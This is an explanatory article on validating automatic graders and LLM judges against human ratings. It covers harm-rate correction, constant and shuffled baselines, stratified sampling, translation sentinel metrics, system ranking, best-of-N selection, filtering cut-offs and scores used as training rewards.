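The defensive prompt appears to help a great deal when the harmless requests are ordinary, but it does more harm than good when they resemble harmful ones. A safety grader tested only on blatant harm and small talk could likewise look good because the test includes no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

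### Correcting a measured harm rate

A grader with known error rates can still give a reasonable estimate of how often a model causes harm. Rearranging Collot and colleagues' formula gives the true rate x from the flagged share y:

x = (y − false-alarm rate) ÷ J

Suppose the judge of the 200 replies flags 10% of a new model's replies. Its false-alarm rate is 6.5% and its J is 0.86, so the corrected harm rate is about 4.1%, less than half the uncorrected 10%.

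The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on both error rates. Varying the catch rate across its interval, from 66% to nearly 100%, gives corrected rates between 3.8% and 5.9%. The false-alarm rate matters more here. A false-alarm rate of 3.4%, the low end of its interval, gives a corrected rate of 7.4%, while 11%, the high end, gives an impossible rate below zero. When harm is rare, most alarms may be false, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected rate.

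The correction fails for a grader that gives every reply the same verdict. A grader that flags nothing has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so J, the difference between them, is also zero, and the formula divides by J. No formula can recover the true rate from this grader's output, because it would flag nothing whether 1% or 50% of the replies were harmful. A grader that is only slightly better has nearly the same problem, because a small J magnifies errors. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

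The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new outputs as on the ones used to check it. Collot and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when a grader favours responses from its own model or a related one.

### A small average difference

Safety papers often include a short check of their judge against people, and the design of that check affects what it can show. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 requests that violate professional ethics in finance, law or medicine. Two language models scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the final score was the average of the two. To check the scores, experts re-rated the responses that five of the models gave to 25 finance requests.

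The average difference between the experts' and the language models' scores was 0.0 to 0.3 points per request, which Hui and colleagues call strong agreement. They don't say whether the differences are signed or absolute. If they are signed, errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a judge that scored 12 responses two points too high and another 12 two points too low would have an average difference of zero.

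If the differences are absolute, they are mean absolute errors and should be compared with the error of a grader that always gives the same score. A grader that always gave 1, the lowest possible score, would have an error equal to the mean human score minus 1. For a model with a mean human score of 1.1, that error would be 0.1, the same as the difference reported for GPT-4o and FinGPT. Such a grader could also easily match the difference of 0.0 for LLaMA Guard if that model refused nearly everything. Hui and colleagues don't give the experts' scores for these responses, so readers can't tell how well a constant score would have done.

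They did consider a similar problem with the models. Every request in the benchmark is harmful, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. They therefore gave the models 2,000 safe questions in each field, and none wrongly refused more than 1.2%. The judge needs a similar check, with enough harmful responses among the 25 to show whether it can recognise them.

### Similar agreement, opposite errors

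Two other papers give enough detail to show what kind of errors their judges make. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether models trained in different ways gave harmful responses. To check the judge, two of the authors labelled 100 responses it had classified as unsafe and 100 it had classified as safe, without seeing its verdicts. Lin and colleagues used 500 responses from five audio models to check a Mistral 7B model trained to recognise harmful compliance.

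| | Kumar and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Agreement of the best constant | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Harmful responses judged safe | 13 of 112 | 3 of 186 |
| Safe responses judged harmful | 1 of 88 | 43 of 314 |

Both judges clearly beat a baseline that always gives the same label, because both samples contain many harmful responses. The judges have similar agreement, but GPT-4o-mini's errors are mostly missed harmful responses, while the Mistral judge mostly flags harmless ones.

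Kumar and colleagues may be too optimistic about the safer models when they conclude that their reported harm rates are "mild under-estimates". People found 13 harmful responses among 100 that the judge had called safe, and the judge calls most of a safe model's responses safe. On three safety benchmarks, the judge flagged 9.9% of responses from models trained with the new method. If 13% of the unflagged responses were also harmful, the true rate would be about 21.5%, more than twice as high.

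The real figure is probably lower, because a safer model should have fewer harmful responses for the judge to miss. The check can't confirm this because it combines responses from untrained, normally trained and newly trained models and doesn't report their errors separately. An estimate for each model would also need to weight the two groups of 100 by how often the judge gives each verdict.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the harmful responses the judge missed make their method's benefit look smaller than it is. By the judge's count, harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, a drop of 13.6 points. The true drop is larger if the judge misses the same share of every model's harmful responses. But it is only 11.7 points if 13% of every model's unflagged responses are harmful. The misses may also have affected training, because the same judge selected the "safe" examples that the models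 learned from.

Lin and colleagues' judge has a simpler fault. All 43 of its false alarms were responses that began with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. Lin and colleagues therefore describe their reported rates of successful attacks as upper bounds. The judge did flag too many responses, 226 compared with the 186 that people found harmful, but it also missed three harmful ones, so the bound isn't strict.

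The false-alarm rate measured in the check can't be used to correct this judge's results for every model. The judge wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe responses in the check, and at that rate it would flag about the same share of a perfectly safe model's responses. Yet with the new defence, it flagged only 0.58% of Qwen2-Audio's responses on one benchmark, and it flagged none of Kimi-Audio's even without the defence. So the false-alarm rate must vary a great deal, probably because a short refusal contains nothing for the judge to misread.

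Lin and colleagues also say that their results, if anything, understate how much the defence helps. That would be true if the judge raised at least as many false alarms with the defence as without it. If models without the defence more often refuse and then explain, some of the measured improvement could come from shorter refusals. The published counts combine both conditions, so readers can't use them to rule this out.

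## Sampling, reporting and baselines that expose an empty grader

When most outputs are good, a random sample gives people few bad ones to rate. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the pool into groups, such as the levels of a score, and drawing a chosen number of items from each.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* chose its 168 images this way. They came from eight conditions of an experiment on planning text for image generators, and a judge had scored each image 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched a description. The researchers drew seven images for every combination of condition and score, so each score made up a third of the sample.

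### Reweighting the sample

A stratified sample has a different mix of items from the pool, so its raw figures can mislead. To estimate a figure for the whole pool, researchers weight each sampled item by the number of pool items it represents, which is the inverse of its chance of selection.

Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 chatbot replies, flagging 500 as bad and passing the other 9,500. People then read 100 replies from each group.

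| Judge's verdict | Replies in pool | Replies read | Found to be bad | Weight | Estimated bad replies in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 95 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 62 | – | 490 |

In the raw sample, 31% of the replies are bad, and the judge caught 60 of those 62 bad replies, or 97%. After reweighting, 4.9% of the pool is bad, and the judge caught 300 of the 490 bad replies, or 61%. The raw catch rate is too high because people read one in five of the flagged replies but only one in 95 of the others.

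Accuracy moves the other way, from 79% in the raw sample to 96.1% in the pool, just above the 95.1% for never flagging anything.

The image study needed the same correction. Omitting it would have distorted the measured gap between the judge and the annotators by more than 0.38 points in one condition, on a scale that spans two points. After the correction, the judge scored images 0.067 points lower than the average annotator did.

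### What to base the draw on

Researchers should say what they based the draw on, because that determines which figures need weights.

| Items drawn by | Correct without weights | Needs weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | Share of each human level that the grader gets right | Precision, accuracy, kappa |
| Grader's score | Share of each grader level that people agree with | Catch rate, accuracy, kappa |
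| System that wrote the output | Results for each system | Results for all systems together |

Sampling by the grader's score takes little extra work, because the grader has already scored everything. But the bad replies it missed are scattered among thousands of good ones, so a sample may contain few of them. In the example, the estimate of 190 missed replies is based on only two that people found in a sample of 100. The 95% interval for that rate is 0.2% to 7.0%, so the judge's catch rate could be anywhere from 31% to 93%, even if the figure of 300 is exact.

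Reading more flagged replies would hardly narrow that range. Developers would do better to read more passed replies, starting with those that look suspicious for other reasons, such as a user complaint or a low score from a second grader. They can still reweight the results if they record each reply's chance of selection.

Sampling items by human score guarantees enough items at each level, but it requires an earlier round of ratings. Some items will have a rare low score only because a rater was harsh or careless. If researchers select items by those scores and then use the same scores as labels, they concentrate the errors in the levels they most wanted to study. They can avoid this by having the selected items rated again and using the new scores as labels.

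Researchers can also add outputs from weaker systems, but a very weak one makes the test too easy. WMT, the main conference on machine translation, runs a yearly contest for graders of translations. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024), Freitag, Mathur and colleagues report excluding one translation system from the comparison because it was far worse than the rest. On English to German, it averaged 13.5 error points per passage and the next worst averaged 5.1, so almost any grader could have ranked it last.

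Reweighting works only if every item in the pool had some chance of selection. The organisers of the 2025 contest chose source texts that a model predicted would be hard to translate, then had people rate only the half whose translations differed most from one another (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). This saved raters from scoring near-identical translations, but the results can't be reweighted to estimate scores for ordinary text.

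The selection may also have changed which graders did best. Three older methods that compare a translation with a human-written reference took the top places for scoring individual passages, ahead of graders trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues suggest harder texts, longer texts and a wider range of languages as possible reasons, but they don't settle the question.

### Comparing systems on the same prompts

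Even a well-weighted sample can be too small to show that a grader favours one system. The image study found no significant differences in bias between conditions, but it had 21 images per condition, too few to detect a bias in one condition smaller than about 0.45 points.

In a second round of ratings, two annotators scored images for 40 new prompts, each under the same four conditions, so the researchers could compare conditions prompt by prompt. The judge rated images made with a short reference description 0.38 points higher than images made with the generator's own, longer plan. The annotators put the difference at 0.03, and the researchers withdrew their claim that the short description was better. Stratified sampling can test whether a judge recognises each level of quality, but testing whether it treats two systems alike requires people to rate both systems' outputs for the same prompts.

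### What to publish about the scores

The most useful addition to a report on a grader is the number of human labels at each level. For the invented set of 200 chatbot replies, these are five counts, from 110 fives down to 6 ones. A reader can use these counts to work out which constant score does best on any measure. For within-one accuracy, the best constant's result is the largest share of labels in any three adjacent levels. Here that share is 93%, at levels 3 to 5, so a grader that always answers 4 is within one level of the human label 93% of the time.

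Without these counts, readers have to work them out from the other published figures, as with the earlier limits on the number of 5s among the essays by English learners. This gives a range at best, and often the figures aren't enough even for that.

A full cross-table of the grader's scores against the human labels is better still. On a five-level scale it has 25 cells, from which a reader can calculate exact accuracy, within-one accuracy, MAE, kappa, QWK and the offset. If the labels are averages, the report should also include the number of ratings per label and the rounding rule.

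Each quality needs its own table, because ratings bunched together on one quality can hide a wide spread on another, as with layout and captions in scientific figures. Researchers should also report results for each system or type of output, as *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) shows. The study tested whether language models could make decompiled code clearer. Decompiled code is readable code that a program reconstructs from compiled software. A judge and one human volunteer rated the usefulness of the same 20 pairs of raw and improved code from 1 to 5.

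| Rater | Raw code | Improved code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The two sets of ratings have a rank correlation of 0.77, which would usually count as good agreement. But the judge's ratings put the improvement at 2.8 times the volunteer's figure, mainly because the judge rated the raw code so low. With only one volunteer, who had no experience of such code, we can't tell which rating is right. The means do show that the size of the improvement is uncertain, and reporting only the correlation would have hidden this.

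### Setting limits before the test

Researchers can also decide in advance when a set of scores is too uniform to use. Asjad did this for a program that checks whether two pieces of code are equivalent. Before seeing any data, he set three conditions:

| Condition | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs the checker could score | at least 80% | 87.2% |
| Ceiling rate | below 0.60 | 0.028 |
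| Informative-pair rate | at least 0.20 | 0.092 |

The checker failed the third condition, so Asjad declared three of his six hypotheses untestable. The checker would have passed a test that only limited the ceiling rate, because its scores bunched at the bottom. On the most heavily optimised programs, the checker matched less than 1% of the code on average.

Asjad later changed one of the checker's settings, which raised the informative-pair rate to 0.193, one pair short of the limit, but he kept the original verdict. Without a limit fixed beforehand, he could easily have called 0.193 close enough. He also notes that trying the checker on one heavily optimised program before the study would have revealed the problem.

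These limits apply to a code checker and don't carry over to human ratings, but the same kind of rule could. For a five-level scale, it could require, for example, that no more than 80% of the labels fall in any three adjacent levels and that every level have at least 30 items. The 200 replies would fail both conditions, so the researchers would have to find more poor replies before testing a judge. Shorter or longer scales would need different limits.

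### From constants to shuffled scores

A single constant is the simplest of several baselines, and a grader should beat the strongest. The table compares the strict judge of the 200 replies with three baselines that use no information about individual replies.

| Predictor | Within-one accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's own scores, shuffled among the replies | 69% |
| Random draws in the same proportions as the human labels | 79% |
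| Constant of 4 | 93% |
| The judge | 87% |

The judge's scores are 18 points more accurate than the same scores shuffled, so they depend on the replies. But only the comparison with the constant shows that they need adjusting before use.

Shuffling finished scores doesn't require running the grader again. A stricter test is to rerun the grader with each reply paired with the wrong question. If its scores barely change, it is probably grading style rather than whether the reply answers the question.

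A shuffled baseline has to use the system's own output. Asjad measured how similar a model's suggested variable names were to the names the original programmer chose. On newly written programs, the average similarity was 0.309. His first baseline compared original names from different programs with each other and came to 0.311, so an early draft concluded that the model did no better than chance. When he compared the model's names with the original names from other programs, the baseline was 0.237, and the model's score was clearly above it.

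The next baselines use some information about each item but not the content to be graded. One gives every item from the same source the same score, like the rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer. Another uses length alone. A third is a model trained to predict human scores from the prompt or source text. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) describes how to train one for translation. If people scored two translations of a source text 76 and 98, the model learns to predict the average, 87, from the source text alone.

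*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) tested several such predictors on the 2024 WMT data. For each translation system, it calculated the rank correlation between a predictor's scores for the source texts and the human scores for that system's translations.

| Predictor | What it reads | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | nothing | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o, asked how hard the text is to translate | source text | 0.077 |
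| Length of the text | source text | 0.121 |
| Model trained on human scores | source text | 0.182 |
| XCOMET, a translation grader | source text and translation | 0.221 |

XCOMET reached a correlation of 0.221, but a model given no translations reached 0.182, so most of XCOMET's correlation could come from identifying which texts are hard. Comparing XCOMET only with random scores would not separate this effect from evaluating the translations.

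### A paired difference with an interval

Once researchers know the strongest baseline, they should report how far the grader is ahead of it on the same items, with an interval. Suppose that only the grader is right on b items and only the baseline is right on c, out of n in all:

Difference = (b − c) ÷ n

Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Of the 200 replies, there are 14 where only the judge is within a point of the human rating and 26 where only the constant score of 4 is. The judge therefore trails by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval for judge minus constant, −12.1 to +0.1). The set is too small to establish that the constant is better.

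Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of replies would give an interval from −11.9 to −0.1, which just excludes zero. That interval is too narrow because the judge and the constant are never wrong on the same reply. More often, a grader and a baseline are wrong on many of the same items, and a paired interval is then the narrower one.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, so if a set has several outputs for each prompt, researchers should first average the differences within each prompt, as the image study did. They should also choose the constant, and train any length or source model, on items outside the comparison.

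### Sentinel metrics in machine translation

Translation researchers have made baselines like these a standard part of their yearly contest, WMT. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel metrics", graders that are given only part of the input they need. One gets only the source text, one only the translation, and one only a human-written reference translation. All three were trained on human scores from WMT between 2017 and 2022. The source-only and reference-only sentinels score a translation without access to it, so a sound test of graders should rank them last.

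In 2023, the WMT organisers pooled all the translations and calculated one correlation between each grader's scores and the human scores. Perrella and colleagues repeated this for Chinese-to-English translation, then compared only translations of the same source text with one another. The table gives the graders' ranks. Graders that didn't differ significantly share a rank.

| Grader | Rank, all translations pooled | Rank, same source text only |
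|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |

Most translation systems make more mistakes on difficult texts, so a grader can do well on the pooled measure by giving every translation of a difficult text a low score. That doesn't help when only translations of the same source are compared. Under that comparison, GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 without training on human scores, rises from seventh to first.

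The best trained graders may have learned the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlate more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). Part of that agreement must come from the two models' similar design and training data. But XCOMET-Ensemble also almost never gave a translation longer than 400 characters a score above 0.9, even though people rated many of those translations as perfect or nearly perfect.

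Length seems to be part of what the source-only sentinel learned too. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trained a model to write texts that this kind of sentinel would rate as hard to translate, and the model tended to write single, very long sentences.

### Two years of sentinels at WMT

WMT included the sentinels in its 2024 contest. To score graders on individual passages, it compared only translations of the same source text, using pairwise accuracy with credit for ties. Two of a grader's scores count as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which is set for each grader on the test data. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a text the same score, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that people rated as tied. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

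| Languages | Source-only sentinel | Best grader | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 42.9% | 54.2% | 20% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 43.5% | 56.1% | 22% |
| English to Spanish | 68.0% | 68.9% | 3% |

All 26 graders scored between 68.0% and 68.9% on Spanish, so the test hardly distinguished a leading grader from one that never saw the translations. The cause is a ceiling effect. Human raters found so few errors in the Spanish translations that 68% of the pairs tied. GPT-4's translations of the same source texts averaged 0.12 error points per passage in Spanish and 1.58 in German. Different companies ran the two sets of ratings with slightly different guidelines, so the Spanish translations may have been better or the Spanish raters more lenient.

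In 2025, Lavie and colleagues again included two sentinels to show where a test may be "too easy" or reward spurious patterns. They report that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as intended. On individual passages, however, the translation-only sentinel scored 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1 (0.489) and well above the other eleven general-purpose language models used as judges. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, below even the source-only sentinel's 0.193. The language models did much better at comparing whole translation systems. GPT-4.1 came first on that task with 0.849, while the translation-only sentinel scored 0.572.

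### Using sentinels to choose a measure

Sentinels can also help researchers choose between measures of agreement. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For every two translations of the same source text, PDP takes the difference between the grader's two scores and the difference between the two human scores. It then calculates a single correlation between these differences across all the texts. This avoids comparing translations of different texts and, unlike pairwise accuracy, accounts for the size of each difference.

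They tested PDP on the 2024 data for English to German, which had 26 graders including the sentinels.

| Measure | Rank of translation-only sentinel | Rank of source-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all translations pooled | 10 | 13 |
| Correlation within each text, then averaged | 11 | 25 (joint last) |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 6 | 25 (joint last) |
| PDP | 16 | 25 (joint last) |

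The source-only sentinel gives clear evidence against pooling because its scores don't depend on the translation. The translation-only sentinel is harder to interpret. It can detect clumsy or ungrammatical writing, which does make a translation worse, so nobody knows exactly how low it should rank. Choosing PDP because it ranks this sentinel lowest assumes that fluency matters much less than accuracy.

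DiIanni and Deutsch therefore also check the top of the ranking. In the 2023 English-to-German data, people rated the same translations in three separate rounds. If human raters are better than automatic graders, a good measure that uses the first round as the reference should rank the second and third rounds highest. PDP ranked them first and second, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

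One extreme score can distort PDP far more than it distorts pairwise accuracy. Such scores are easier to find and correct than random noise, which affected PDP less. Researchers who use PDP on a set with a ceiling effect should still check the few very low labels by hand, because those labels produce the largest differences and so carry the most weight.

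## What a quality grader barely better than a constant can be used for

How closely a grader must agree with people depends on what it is used for. A grader that ranks two translation systems correctly over a thousand passages may be no help in choosing between two translations of one sentence.

| Use | What to check against human ratings |
|---|---|
| Reporting a system's average | Whether the grader's average moves when the human average does |
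| Ranking systems | Whether the grader's errors favour one system |
| Choosing the best of several answers | The order of answers to the same prompt |
| Filtering | Errors that cross the cut-off |
| Training a model | Differences among that model's own answers |

### Reporting a system's average

On the invented set of 200 chatbot replies, a constant of 4.3 gives the right average because 4.3 is the mean human label. But the constant would still give 4.3 if people rated the chatbot's next version 3.8 on average.

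A weak grader has a milder form of this problem. A calibrated grader's scores are less spread out than the labels, so if they correlate with the labels at r, their average moves by only about r² times the change in the human average. At a correlation of 0.3, a half-point drop in the human average would lower the grader's average by less than 0.05 points. The strict judge of the 200 replies would show about three quarters of that half-point drop, or 0.37 points, even though its squared error is no better than the constant's. Its offset of −0.55 cancels out when a developer compares the new average with the old one.

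Correcting a grader's scores for an offset only works if the offset stays the same, and it may not. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and model scores for 242 customer-service conversations. On the telecom conversations, the human average for turn efficiency was 0.83 to 0.97 times the model judges' average, depending on the judge and the set-up. For safety around irreversible actions, it was 4.0 to 6.1 times the judges' average. On the retail conversations, the safety ratio was only 1.2 to 1.8, so a correction calculated from one type of conversation would have failed on the other.

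### Ranking systems

To rank two systems, a grader only has to put their averages in the right order, so errors on individual items can cancel out. Suppose the errors favour neither system, and the grader's score differences between the two systems' answers correlate at r with the human raters' differences. The grader then needs about 1/r² times as many items as human raters would to establish which system is better. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 11 times as many, which may still cost little. A constant gives both systems the same score, so it can't rank them however many items are used.

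Errors that favour one system don't cancel out. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to reading two temperatures with two inaccurate thermometers. The order is safe if the difference between the thermometers' errors is smaller than the difference between the temperatures. For two systems with human averages μ₁ and μ₂ and grader errors ε₁ and ε₂, the condition is

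|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

If the condition fails, the grader may reverse the order of two systems or only exaggerate the gap between them, depending on which system the errors favour. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and outputs from Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 points could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, the judge would reverse any human preference for Claude smaller than 0.18 points.

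In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how well judges that often disagree with people on single items can rank systems. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Five judges compared the same answers in both orders. The human votes clearly favoured one system in 23 pairs of systems. The last column shows on how many of those pairs the judge also had a clear favourite, and how often that favourite matched the human one.

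| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Rank correlation across nine systems (Kendall's tau) | Same favourite as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku were almost always right about which system people preferred, even though a kappa of 0.3 would usually count as poor. Kappa probably understates the quality of these judges. Each comparison has only one user's vote, which may be idiosyncratic. Han and Kim also left out votes for a tie, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement.

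Flash-Lite and Haiku usually needed only 25 verdicts to settle on the system people preferred. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on it for 6, 8 and 16 of 23 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Where a judge leans towards the wrong system, more verdicts only make the wrong answer look more certain. A second judge may not expose the error, since Flash-Lite and Haiku both chose the wrong system for one pair.

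Good agreement on rankings can also come from human judgments used alongside the grader's. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) ranked search systems using 256 human judgments of documents and automatic labels for the rest. Labelling all the remaining documents "not relevant", a constant grade, agreed with people less than chance would (an alpha of −0.34). But on one pair of measures, the resulting ranking of systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the fully human one. Since the constant grade is the same for every document, the information in that ranking must have come from the human judgments.

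### The size of a gap

A correct ranking may not be enough for someone deciding whether a better system is worth its price. Asjad's judge preferred the same version of the code as the volunteer but made the improvement look 2.8 times as large.

Shih, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, had three people and a Gemini 3 Pro judge score three models' answers from 0 to 5. The judge ranked the models in the same order as the average human score on all four types of task. Shih and colleagues describe the judge as slightly stricter than people, typically by 0.1 to 0.3 points. But their published averages show that its offset depends on the model:

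| Judge's average minus human average | Text | Audio | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.37 |

On video, Gemini leads Phi-4 by 0.71 points in the human scores and 1.42 in the judge's. The judge may favour a model from its own family, although the video set has only 50 items and the three human raters also differed from one another. Gemini's lead is large enough that any such bias doesn't change the order. The order of Phi-4 and Qwen is less certain, because the gap between them shrinks from 0.18 points in the human scores to 0.06 in the judge's.

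### Correcting a grader with some human ratings

A developer who has human ratings for a random sample of items can use them to correct the grader's scores on the rest. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference to the difference between two systems:

Estimate = human difference on rated items + λ × (grader's difference on unrated items − grader's difference on rated items)

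Each difference is an average over items, and λ sets how much weight the grader gets. The grader's offset appears in both bracketed terms and cancels out. If the grader is a constant, the bracketed expression is zero, which leaves the estimate from the human ratings alone.

With many unrated items and the best λ, the method saves about r² of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between the grader's score differences and people's. That is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 36% for 0.6. The method also works for a single system's average. For the 200 chatbot replies, using the strict judge would save nearly half of the ratings, even though its skill score is zero.

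Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations. When they used only the scores of GEMBA, a language-model grader, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The method's corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. The usual significance test can give too many false positives when few items are rated, so Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test in that case.

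### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one that a grader scores highest. The grader has to rank answers to the same prompt, so knowing which prompts are harder doesn't help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference between these two abilities on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the released data included a reference score for each answer.

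Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Choosing the judge's top answer gave only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given over random ones. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from four.

The overall correlation is misleading because 81% of the variance in the reference scores is between prompts. A grader that gave all four answers to a prompt their average reference score would correlate at 0.90 (the square root of 0.81) with the reference scores, but it would choose among those answers no better than chance. When Landesberg compared only answers to the same prompt, GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.27.

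Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the final choice among them was random.

Landesberg tried several remedies:

- **Recalibration.** Adjusting the scores without changing their order raised five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but did nothing for their choices.
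- **Direct comparison.** With only two answers per prompt, asking the judge which was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. With four answers and every pair compared, direct comparison did worse than separate scores for both judges tested, though on only 100 and 40 prompts.
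- **Repeated scoring.** On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when they were close gave most of that gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Adding answer length to the recalibration helped the judges choose slightly better answers, mostly by breaking ties. But when the adjusted scores favoured one of two answers, it was less often the better one. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how features such as length and sentiment shift a judge's scores, and then corrects for them. This improved agreement with human ratings for six judges, but that alone doesn't establish that the method would choose better answers to a given prompt.

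Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to get half of the possible improvement, and 0.76 to get three quarters. These figures are rough, because ties can leave a judge with much less of the improvement. The test answers also need to be as similar to each other as the ones the system will choose between. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the judge's share of the possible improvement from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

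### Filtering at a cut-off

Filtering requires only a yes or no for each item, so a grader's error matters only if it puts an item on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose a company wants to publish only the chatbot replies that people would rate 4 or 5, which are 170 of the 200.

| Rule | Good replies published | Poor replies published | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 170 of 170 | 30 of 30 | 85.0% |
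| Publish if the judge gives at least 4 | 125 of 170 | 3 of 30 | 76.0% |
| Publish if the judge gives at least 3 | 165 of 170 | 10 of 30 | 92.5% |

With the cut-off at 4, filtering with the strict judge leads to more mistakes than publishing everything. Lowering the cut-off to 3 makes the same scores useful, although the company should test the new cut-off on other replies. The graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on essays by English learners were also too strict, so a filter set at 4 would have rejected nearly everything.

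A grader with excellent within-one accuracy can also make a bad filter. A grader that swapped humans' 3s and 4s but matched every other rating would be within one point on all 200 replies. With the cut-off at 4, though, it would make the wrong decision on 76 of them, for an accuracy of 62%.

### Scores as a training reward

Developers also use graders to train models. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If every answer gets the same score, training has no basis for favoring one over another.

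A grader can order answers perfectly and still train a model slowly if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training slows as the variance of the scores given to answers to the same prompt shrinks. They also trained a small language model with several graders, after putting all the scores on a common scale. One grader ordered every pair of answers correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the model more slowly than graders that ordered 59% to 66% of the model's answer pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They used another model's scores as the measure of true quality, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what people would prefer.

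The perfectly ordered grader would have been ideal for choosing the best of several answers, however small its score differences were. Wide score differences alone don't make a grader good for training. In a second experiment, training with the grader whose scores varied most raised that grader's own scores the most, but quality didn't rise to match because the grader was inaccurate.

Some training methods rescale the scores, which can magnify small differences. GRPO, a widely used one, takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven answers get a 4.00 and the eighth gets a 4.01. After rescaling, the eighth has the same advantage as if it had scored a 5. If the extra 0.01 came from length or formatting, training would reward that feature as strongly as a one-point improvement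 in quality.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this effect in training a model to recommend items. If only one list in a group contained an item that one of 40 people had named, that list could get the same advantage as a list with an item that all 40 had named. One training run became unstable under this rescaling, but another was stable once the researchers controlled for length.

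Developers can check for part of this problem before training. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) suggests scoring the same answer several times to estimate the judge's random error. If that error is large compared with the real differences between answers in a group, the training signal is mostly noise. Repeated scoring won't reveal a consistent bias toward longer answers, because the bias would be present every time. Detecting it requires human ratings of short and long answers to the same prompts.
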